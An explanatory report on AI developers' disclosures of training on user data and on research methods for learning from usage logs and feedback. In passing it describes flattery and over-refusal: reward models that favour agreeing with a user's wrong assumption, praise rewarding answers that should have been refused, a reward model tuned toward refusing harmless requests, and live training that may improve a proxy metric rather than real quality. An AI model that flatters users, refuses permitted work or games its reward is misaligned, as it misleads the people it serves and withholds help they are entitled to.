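A developer that has permission to train on data may not have done so. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU to publish a summary of each model's training content, using a template from the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

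The template has two yes-or-no questions on user data. Developers state whether they trained the model on people's interactions with it, such as prompts, and whether they trained it on data from users of their other products and services. Those who answer yes to the second question must describe those products and services in general terms.

| Model | Trained on use of this model? | Trained on data from other products? | What the description names |
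|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No | Yes | ChatGPT and Codex, when individuals use them |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | Yes | The same |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Chats and coding sessions from users who gave feedback or permission, and employees' use of internal models |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Facebook and Instagram |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash (Microsoft) | No | Yes | Prompts and context from individuals' GitHub Copilot accounts |

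OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes the data from its products as "interactions", and an interaction with ChatGPT is a conversation with one of OpenAI's models. This makes OpenAI's "no" easy to misread. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, takes the answers for GPT-5.5 to mean that OpenAI trained on data from products like ChatGPT and Codex, but not on logs of people's interactions with a model, a distinction that the summary's wording doesn't support.

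The dates suggest a simpler explanation. The public could not have used either model while OpenAI was collecting its training data. OpenAI finished collecting data for GPT-5.5 by February 2026 and put the model on the European market on 23 April. It finished collecting data for GPT-6 Astra by 6 August and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI could therefore answer no about the new model and still have trained it on a very large number of conversations with older ones. Microsoft gives the same pair of answers, and the data it describes plainly consists of people's prompts to an AI assistant.

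Anthropic's "yes" may reflect a different reading of the question more than a different practice. The company might count earlier Claude models as the same model, or it might be referring to its employees' use of internal versions. The summary doesn't explain which.

Meta answers yes to both questions but names only Facebook and Instagram, without explaining how it used conversations with its AI assistant. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives "user chats with Gemini Apps" as an example of the data on which Google trains "AI models". The summary covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes several models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't establish which of them were trained on chats. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* does list both data from Google's products and "user interactions with the model" among that model's training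 data.

Microsoft's description is by far the most informative of these. Microsoft used the Copilot prompts as starting material for reinforcement learning and to train a reward model, which scores answers. It did not train the model to imitate the answers in its logs. Before training, it removed identifying information, images and safety-sensitive material.

Usage data can reach a released model within weeks. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which covers the previous version, lists the same Copilot data, limited to the period after GitHub's new terms took effect on 24 April. Microsoft released that model on 2 June, 39 days later.

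### User data comes and goes in Anthropic's system cards

Developers also describe training data in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany new models. In March 2024, Anthropic stated in its model card for Claude 3 that it had not trained those models on any prompts or outputs from users or customers, including people with free accounts. In May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it listed data from users who had opted in among its training data.

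The mention was gone by the following spring. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists public information from the internet, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic used the same wording for Claude Opus 4.7 and again in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. All three lists came after the company changed its consumer terms to allow training by default.

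In its July 2026 EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answers yes to both questions, and its current policy still lists users' inputs and outputs as a source, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company had stopped training on user data. The term "private datasets" is also broad enough to cover stored conversations, and Anthropic may only have shortened the wording in the cards. Still, someone who read only the 2025 and 2026 cards could easily infer that Anthropic had stopped training on users' data just when its terms had made more of it available.

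### California's disclosures

A California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the law's twelve disclosure items, which include the sources and size of the datasets, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information. None directly requires developers to disclose whether they trained on people's conversations with their models.

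OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers user data in part of one sentence. It lists information that users "provide or generate" as a source and adds that users can opt out. Anthropic's disclosure mentions "opted-in user contributions", which the company collects throughout a model's development. Goodwin, a law firm, notes that neither company names a specific dataset and that the law doesn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs. xAI has sued California over the law, arguing among other things that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets.

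In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Anthropic's answers are too vague to satisfy the law. For example, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the period in which it collected data, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps would matter whoever drafted the disclosure, and Johnston bases the claim that it was AI-generated mainly on an AI-text detector.

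Johnston also objects that Anthropic's description of its datasets as containing "billions of tokens" looks far too low. Anthropic's EU summary supports this, putting the text used for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its competitors', and finds OpenAI's and xAI's similarly vague.

### How much a "yes" can prove

On the EU template, developers have to state whether they used a source, but not how much of it. A developer that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens would have to answer yes whether the data included a single 1,000-token chat (one part in ten billion) or a billion chats of that length (a tenth of the total).

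Developers also don't have to state in the template at which stage of training they used the data. A modest number of records may affect a model's behaviour more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, where they would be a tiny part of the text. Microsoft named the stage anyway, but did not disclose how many prompts it had used or whether they had improved the model. GitHub reported that code suggestions improved after it trained on data from Microsoft employees' use, but it did so in an announcement to users, not in a required disclosure.

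Maynard points out that nobody outside the companies audits the answers. Researchers have begun to grade the documents, but a developer could get high marks for a clear and complete account that was untrue. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave the user-data part of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary 74 out of 100 for transparency and 50 for usefulness. According to the lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), one weakness was that readers had to piece together the description from several places.

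Finding the summaries takes work because the EU has no central register. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) complains that its researchers found some almost by accident, and that most developers seem to treat the summaries as a formality. The lab's count has since risen to 80 summaries, and another 46 models appear to need one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

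The lab adds, citing Euractiv, that the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026 and is investigating compliance. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can fairly easily establish that a summary is missing, but to catch a false "no" it would have to examine the training data or find somebody who had.

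## How are usage logs and feedback turned into training?

A developer that has permission to train on a clerk's session still has to turn it into something a model can learn from. The session records what the clerk asked, what the assistant did and what the clerk typed next, but it rarely includes a correct answer or a score. Developers can use such records to shape a later model in four ways, which differ in whether that model ever trains on the clerk's words.

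| Route | What the developer takes from use | Does users' text enter the new model's training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected transcripts | Requests and answers, sometimes with users' replies | Yes |
| A reward model | Ratings or signs of satisfaction, which train a second model to score answers | Not necessarily, since it trains the reward model and the new model can practise on other requests |
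| Tests and practice tasks | The kinds of mistake that people run into | Only if the developer copies real requests instead of writing new ones |
| Live comparison | Counts of which candidate model users prefer | No |

The simplest way to use transcripts is to train a model further on the answers in them, which makes it more likely to write similar answers, including bad ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the small model Qwen3-4B and a collection of real conversations. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Some of the logged answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

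Comparing models on live users requires the least conversation text. The developer sends some requests to one candidate checkpoint and some to another, or shows users two answers side by side, and releases the model that does better. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets people rank side-by-side answers from two anonymous models. Users' choices can decide which model everyone gets even if no conversation enters the training data. A promise not to train on a firm's text therefore doesn't by itself stop the firm's use from shaping a later model.

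Detecting a small improvement takes a lot of use. If two models are about equally good, the margin of error on the win rate is 4.9 percentage points after 400 choices and 1 point after 10,000. A developer with millions of users can easily collect 10,000 choices, but a builders' merchant can't.

### From "no, I meant last quarter" to a training example

A thumbs-down is explicit feedback that a user disliked something. Most feedback is implicit, so software has to infer it from what users do next.

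Suppose that on 10 November a clerk asks the accounts assistant how much the firm spent with Harcourt Tiles "in the quarter". The assistant adds up the invoices since 1 October and answers £6,200. The clerk replies "no, I meant last quarter", and the assistant gives £9,400 for July to September. A developer could turn this log entry into a training example in five steps.

| Step | Result | What can go wrong |
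|---|---|---|
| Cut out the exchange | The request, the £6,200 answer and the reply | An earlier message that showed which quarter the clerk meant may be lost |
| Label the reply | A correction of the previous answer | The clerk may have changed the question, or worded it badly |
| State the lesson | "The clerk wanted July to September" | The software may write the broader rule "'the quarter' means the last full quarter" |
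| Find a better answer | £9,400 for July to September | A model that rewrites the answer without access to the accounts may invent a figure |
| Save the example | The original request, with £9,400 marked as better and £6,200 as worse | The clerk's reply is missing, so nothing in the request explains why £9,400 is better |

The last error is the easiest to miss because every earlier step can be right. The clerk did want £9,400, but a model trained on this example learns to answer an ambiguous question as though it were clear. The next person who asks about "the quarter" may want the current one. A better training example would give both totals with their dates, or ask which quarter the clerk meant.

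The assistant's second answer may also be no better than its first. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared models' answers before and after a user complained. Even when the scoring model was given the complaint, it rated the second answer higher only 58% of the time in logs from LMSYS, which come from Chatbot Arena, and 74% of the time in WildChat, where people got free use of GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

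Labelling is unreliable too. Liu and colleagues sorted feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. The clerk's reply could count as a rephrased request or as a correction. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini do the same. Only 61% of the messages GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback actually were, and it found just 36% of the real cases. Newer models probably do better, but people find the task hard too. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact type was 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

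When users don't reply, a developer can estimate their satisfaction from their behaviour. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) does this for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on search pages. One misread action can distort the estimate, so the method removes each behaviour signal in turn and predicts the user's satisfaction again. If removing a signal changes the prediction, training rewards the model for interpreting that signal correctly. An accounting product would need similar care, because a clerk who deletes an entry may have found an error or may just have received the same invoice twice.

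### A second model that predicts satisfaction

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, built a reward model from WildChat without asking anyone to rate an answer. A language model sorted users' follow-ups into explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers left out the neutral ones and numbered the rest from 1 to 4, which gave them 186,000 labelled answers. They then trained the reward model to predict *y*, the level of the user's reaction, from the conversation and the answer alone. Its score for an answer is

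*R* = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3).

Suppose it gives the £6,200 answer a 90% chance of avoiding outright rejection, a 40% chance of a positive reaction and a 10% chance of explicit satisfaction. The score is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.4.

To test whether such scores can improve another model, Peng and colleagues took 20,000 requests from a separate public dataset and had Llama-3.1-8B write eight answers to each. The reward model scored the answers, and Llama was then trained to be more likely to write the highest-scoring one and less likely to write the lowest-scoring one. Its average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model did the scoring. The largest gains were on open-ended requests. Llama did not train on the WildChat conversations in this final stage, so users' text influenced it only through the reward model's scores.

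With the same amount of data, reward models also did better when the feedback came from ten times as many people. This favours developers who can pool logs from many customers, because one person's odd reactions then affect the model less.

A few bad labels can make a reward model much worse at judging refusals. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of their data. With those labels corrected, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of tests on sensitive requests, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. But the corrections also made it less likely to prefer the helpful answer to harmless requests (72% of the time, down from 97%), so a model trained on its scores might refuse too much.

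### Self-distillation: training a model on its own hindsight

A reward model reduces a user's reply to one number, so "no, I meant last quarter" and "no, the VAT is wrong" could get the same score. In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues published a method that keeps the content of the reply. It relies on the fact that a model can often answer better once a correction is in its context.

The method runs the model over the logged answer twice without writing a new one. In the first pass the context contains the conversation up to the request, *x*. In the second it also contains the user's later reply, *o*, with an instruction to use it as a guide. Each pass gives a probability for every token *y*ᵢ of the answer, and the comparison between them is the learning signal:

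Aᵢ = log [ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns. If "October" has a probability of 0.60 in the first pass and 0.06 once the clerk's reply is in the context, the ratio is 0.1 and its logarithm is −2.3, so training makes "October" less likely after that request. A pound sign that is equally likely in both passes scores 0, so training doesn't push its probability up or down.

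The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position:

loss = Σᵢ KL( π(· | *x*, earlier tokens) ‖ π̄(· | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) )

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The bar over the second π means that each update holds that set fixed and changes only the first. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities without the reply towards its probabilities with the reply, so the trained model should give the better answer without needing a complaint first. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with one more message in its context, instead of the usual larger model.

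In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds a sentence, and the user objects. The second pass lowers the probability of the extra words. When a user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the two passes give nearly the same probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from the message. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate step to filter out unrelated replies.

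The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations. One version used conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback, which make up about 3% of WildChat. The other used conversations chosen at random.

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
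| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest, but they came from ordinary conversations without ratings or corrected answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 points in maths and coding, while two models from another family improved by less than 2 points on every test. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the model was rescoring other models' answers. If a developer used logs of its own model's work, the answers would more closely match what the model being trained would write.

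Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 exchanges, it won over 95%. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's style soon reversed too. The same model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the answers, so the results might have been weaker with real people.

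The method still lowers the probability of "October" after a request in which the clerk never specified the quarter, as in the last row of the "last quarter" table. The researchers also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases whatever the replying user values. They warn that it doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

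### Practice tasks built from failures

A developer may learn more by watching people struggle with a product than by reading their comments. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with websites that two AI models had written. Twenty-four people each tried one task on each of 15 sites while a browser extension recorded their screens, then wrote comments. Gemini 3.8 used the recordings to list bugs and places where people got confused, and a coding agent then repaired the sites.

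To learn from a repaired site, the model needs an example of writing a good site from the start. The researchers' system, RELIEF, traces each changed line back to the step at which the model wrote it and corrects that step. The model then trains on the corrected record, in which it builds the better site on the first attempt. The training data never includes the recordings themselves.

The researchers trained separate versions of each model on lessons from four sources, then had each version build 14 new sites. An AI agent tried 184 tasks on each set of sites.

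| Source of the lessons | Tasks completed, Inkling-Small | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Recordings of people | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| People's written comments | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| An AI agent using the sites | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| An AI agent reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Training on recordings of people produced the best results, but training on an AI agent's use of the sites did almost as well, with four fewer tasks finished for Inkling-Small and two fewer for Qwen. Since an AI agent also did the testing, the test may have missed difficulties that only people have. In a blind comparison, six people chose between pairs of sites 400 times. They rated the versions trained on recordings of people highest for both models, but the margins of error overlapped.

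Reading the code produced the longest lists of problems and the best repairs to existing sites, but the worst ratings after training. Feedback that helps fix an existing product can evidently be poor for teaching a model to build a new one. Written comments, the closest to what people type into a feedback box, helped one model and hurt the other.

A developer of accounting assistants could use the same method without copying anyone's financial records. If many logs show assistants posting invoices before checking for a rebate, staff can invent suppliers, contracts and invoices that test for that mistake. The invented tasks have known answers, so software can score the model's work automatically. Developers can also build tests directly from real requests. WildBench, for example, has 1,024 questions that people selected from the same source as WildChat.

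### Does it help to know what the user complained about?

Liu and colleagues tested this most directly. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers for each of 20,000 exchanges in which users had complained, one given only the original request and the other also given the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small models on each set of answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

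| Model and source of logs | MT-Bench, complaint ignored | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint ignored | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on complex ones. On WildBench, Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less exactly. For instance, an assistant trained on the "last quarter" example might second-guess a clerk who clearly asked for October.

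The experiment also shows how easily a study can credit feedback with gains that have another source. Mistral scored only 3.09 on MT-Bench before training, and most of its improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, whether or not GPT-4o-mini had been shown the user's complaint. When Liu and colleagues instead trained Vicuna to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised, its MT-Bench score barely changed and its WildBench score fell.

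*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) argues that such results understate the value of feedback because AI judges fail to notice good corrections. The researchers took 500 difficult questions with strong answers and had Gemini 3 Flash make four damaged copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each tried to improve the 2,000 damaged answers, with or without feedback that explained the error. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 real complaints.

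| Model making the repair | Inserted errors fixed without feedback | With feedback | Real complaints resolved without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Even just saying that the answer was wrong helped a little, raising Gemini's rate by 3.4 points on a smaller set of the inserted errors.

The researchers then looked at real complaints that only the version with feedback had resolved. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two answers without seeing the complaint, and it preferred the successful one just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. Models with feedback tended to change the substance of their answers, while models without it made more stylistic changes, which the judge favored. Judges also did worse on problems they couldn't fix themselves.

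The evidence from inserted errors is much better than that from real complaints. The automatic check of whether an answer was fixed agreed well with a person's verdict on inserted errors (0.81 on the same kind of scale as above), but only at 0.24 on real complaints. For real complaints, the check also covered whether the answer had addressed the user's message, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has seen that message.

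The title's "Can not Detect" is also too strong, because Gemini repaired most of the inserted errors without help. But it missed about one in seven, and those are the cases where a user has something to teach it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model, so their results don't overturn those of Liu and colleagues. Biased judging could explain part of the loss on WildBench, where GPT-4 scored the answers. But GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where using the complaints mostly helped, so a general bias against feedback can't fully explain the loss. A judge that fails mainly on hard questions would fit both results. Repeating the training experiment on complex tasks with automatic checks, such as code or arithmetic, would help show whether the judging was at fault.

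### Choosing which lessons to train on

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for any developer that uses a model to filter the feedback users give it. A correction that looks strange to the model may contain valuable knowledge that the model lacks, or it may be nonsense.

The UNO system turns each complaint into written rules and groups similar requests. It then has the model predict the rules from the requests alone. If the predictions for a group come close to what users wanted, UNO trains an adapter to answer such requests directly and keeps the adapter only if it passes a check. For the other groups, it trains a critic that comments on a draft answer so that the unchanged model can revise it.

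Some made-up numbers show why predictability is a useful filter. Suppose half of all rules are good, and the model can predict 60% of the good ones but only 10% of the bad ones. The share of bad rules among the predictable ones is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 14%,

and among the unpredictable ones it is 69%. But the unpredictable group also holds 40% of the good rules, including most of what the model didn't already know. No model could predict that Harcourt refunds 5%, so UNO would treat the clerk's correction with suspicion. The critic gives such lessons a second chance without letting them change how the model writes its first draft.

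UNO improved Qwen3-8B on all four groups of tasks in MemoryBench, a test of learning from feedback, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Training a single adapter on the same prepared examples was much less reliable. With the model phi-4, for instance, one such method cut the score on tasks with long inputs and short answers from 46.5 to 32.6, while UNO raised it to 52.6. The critic makes extra calls to the model, so the average answer took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

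*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) describes SLIFT, which limits where a lesson applies. SLIFT splits each reply into points and compares each point with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every correct answer needed it, a "Spec" if it is a preference that suits this case but not necessarily others, and a "Null" if it offers nothing reliable to learn.

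The same reply can fall into any of these categories, depending on the original request. Suppose the assistant totals the current quarter's spending and the clerk replies, "no, I meant last quarter". The reply is a Fix if the clerk had asked for last quarter's spending, and a Spec if the clerk had asked only about "the quarter". If the clerk had asked for "this quarter", the reply contradicts the request and should be a Null.

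SLIFT uses a version of self-distillation to train one adapter on Fixes, so that the Fixes become the model's normal behaviour. A second adapter is trained on Specs. It takes the request and the first adapter's answer as input, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. In the tests, it altered fewer than a fifth of the answers.

On MemoryBench, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 49.6. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same adapter lowered another model, Ministral3-14B, from 53.2 to 51.1. When the researchers stopped training the second adapter to leave good answers unchanged, Ministral3-14B's score for following exact instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

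Both systems got their best results with simulated users, who give unusually clear feedback. For SLIFT, a model checked whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. It met all four conditions in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 50% of the real ones from WildChat. After training on real feedback, Ministral's win rate against the logged answers rose by only about 1 point, although its scores for instruction-following and open-ended answers rose by 2.5 to 4 points.

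### Whose feedback reaches the model?

Few people tell a model that it has done well. Peng and colleagues found that 82% of 10,000 WildChat follow-ups were neutral, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, partly because they counted rephrased requests and questions about missing details. The amount of feedback in a log therefore depends a good deal on how the developer defines feedback.

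Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose the accounts assistant posts 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. Clerks correct 30 of the errors, praise 10 correct entries and say nothing about the rest. If the developer uses only the comments, three quarters of the examples are failures, although the assistant was right 90% of the time. If the developer counts silence as approval, 70 of the 970 approved examples are wrong. Those 70 are the errors that clerks find hardest to spot, and a model trained on them could make more of them.

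Learning only from clear feedback avoids such mistakes but yields few lessons. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, one version of the model learned only when the user explicitly praised the result. The system never misread a reaction, but it collected at most seven lessons over 14 days and 420 requests. Three of the five runs did nearly as well as runs trained on true outcomes, while the other two hardly improved.

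Praise can also reward bad answers. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised models for answering questions they should have refused. The same problem could arise in ordinary office work. Suppose an accounts clerk asks whether the whole cost of a new van can go under this month's expenses, the assistant wrongly agrees, and the clerk types "great, that's what I thought". If the assistant had answered correctly, the clerk might have typed "are you sure?" instead. A reward model trained on those two replies would favour agreement, because it predicts the clerk's reaction, not whether the answer is correct.

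A correction may be accurate and sincere but apply to only one employer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and 47.9% was classified that way. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and later wanted it to be vegan. Workplaces probably have more of these specific requirements than recipe chats do.

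"Last quarter" can mean different months at different firms. If a clerk types it on 10 November, it means July to September at a firm whose financial year ends in December, but August to October at one whose year ends in January. If both firms' corrections enter the same training set, the model may learn the more common calendar and give the second firm a plausible but wrong total. SLIFT's second adapter can't solve this by itself because its only inputs are the request and the draft answer, so the firm's year-end has to be somewhere in the context.

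## Which released models are known to have been shaped by their users' feedback?

Researchers have mostly tested these training methods on small models that never became products. Commercial developers rarely explain what their users' feedback changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged in their 2026 EU summaries that they train on user data, but none described a resulting change in a model. A few developers have described how people's use of a product shaped a model that they released, or at least tested with the public.

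### InstructGPT: customers' questions, contractors' answers

An early case is InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. By January 2022, these models were the default on OpenAI's API (OpenAI, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the training prompts came from customers who had used an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. A recurring notice told those customers that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers left out data from customers using the API in their own products, removed personal information from the training prompts and took at most 200 prompts from any one user.

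OpenAI's customers contributed only prompts to InstructGPT's training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Customers' use therefore determined which tasks the model practised, but the contractors judged its answers, and customers' own reactions were not used directly in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

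### Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor, the coding tool now called Grok Build, trains its completion model, Tab, on users' reactions to its suggestions. Tab predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type or move the cursor, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can collect many acceptances and rejections without asking for ratings.

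Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore does best by showing the first and withholding the second. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. In 2022, GitHub Copilot apparently used a small separate model to block suggestions it scored as unpromising, whereas Cursor changed Tab's own weights so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

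The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but users rejected fewer. If they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old version, they would accept about 25 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

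Programmers got about as much help as before with far fewer interruptions. This result is good evidence that pooled reactions from many users changed a released model, because the reward was designed to produce this change. It is weaker evidence that Tab got better at programming. Jain also doesn't report results for a version trained without the live feedback, so other changes to the model could have contributed.

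### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code while a programmer supervises. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains it on live use. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into reward signals. It then updates all of the model's weights, whereas most of the private training services use a small adapter. Cursor runs automated tests on the new checkpoint, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so users could get several new versions in a day.

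Cursor tested the method on live users of Composer 1.5 who had chosen Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These figures are hard to judge because Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates, how many people took part, how long the test ran, the margins of error or how many checkpoints separated the two versions. They also don't make clear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 points would bring it to 6.9%. Some users may have complained less because they got their answers sooner. And if Cursor's reward includes signals close to these measures, as seems likely, the results show that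 training improved what it was meant to improve, but it may not have made the software better.

Composer also learns most of its programming from sources other than its users' feedback. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained that model further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Live feedback therefore adjusts a model that can already program well. Jackson and colleagues still want that feedback because the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself.

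### Why old feedback is worth less

Both Cursor models depend on quick releases for a mathematical reason. Let π(*a* | *s*, θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the reward. The model's average reward in that situation is

*J*(θ) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*, θ) × *R*(*s*, *a*).

To raise *J*, training needs its slope with respect to the weights, written ∇*J*. Since the slope of log π equals the slope of π divided by π,

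∇*J*(θ) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*, θ) × ∇log π(*a* | *s*, θ) × *R*(*s*, *a*).

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the model itself takes. Cursor can estimate it by letting the model work, recording the rewards and averaging ∇log π × *R* over the records. But the estimate is only correct if the records came from the same weights Cursor is about to change.

Suppose a checkpoint makes edit A 80% of the time and edit B 20% of the time, and an update reverses those shares. The old records contain four reactions to A for every reaction to B, although the new checkpoint mostly makes B. Cursor could correct the imbalance by giving each reaction to B a weight of four and each reaction to A a weight of a quarter. But a few records of B would then dominate the next update, and misreading even one of them could badly distort it. Releasing the new checkpoint and recording how users react to it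 avoids this problem. Jain says that, for Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

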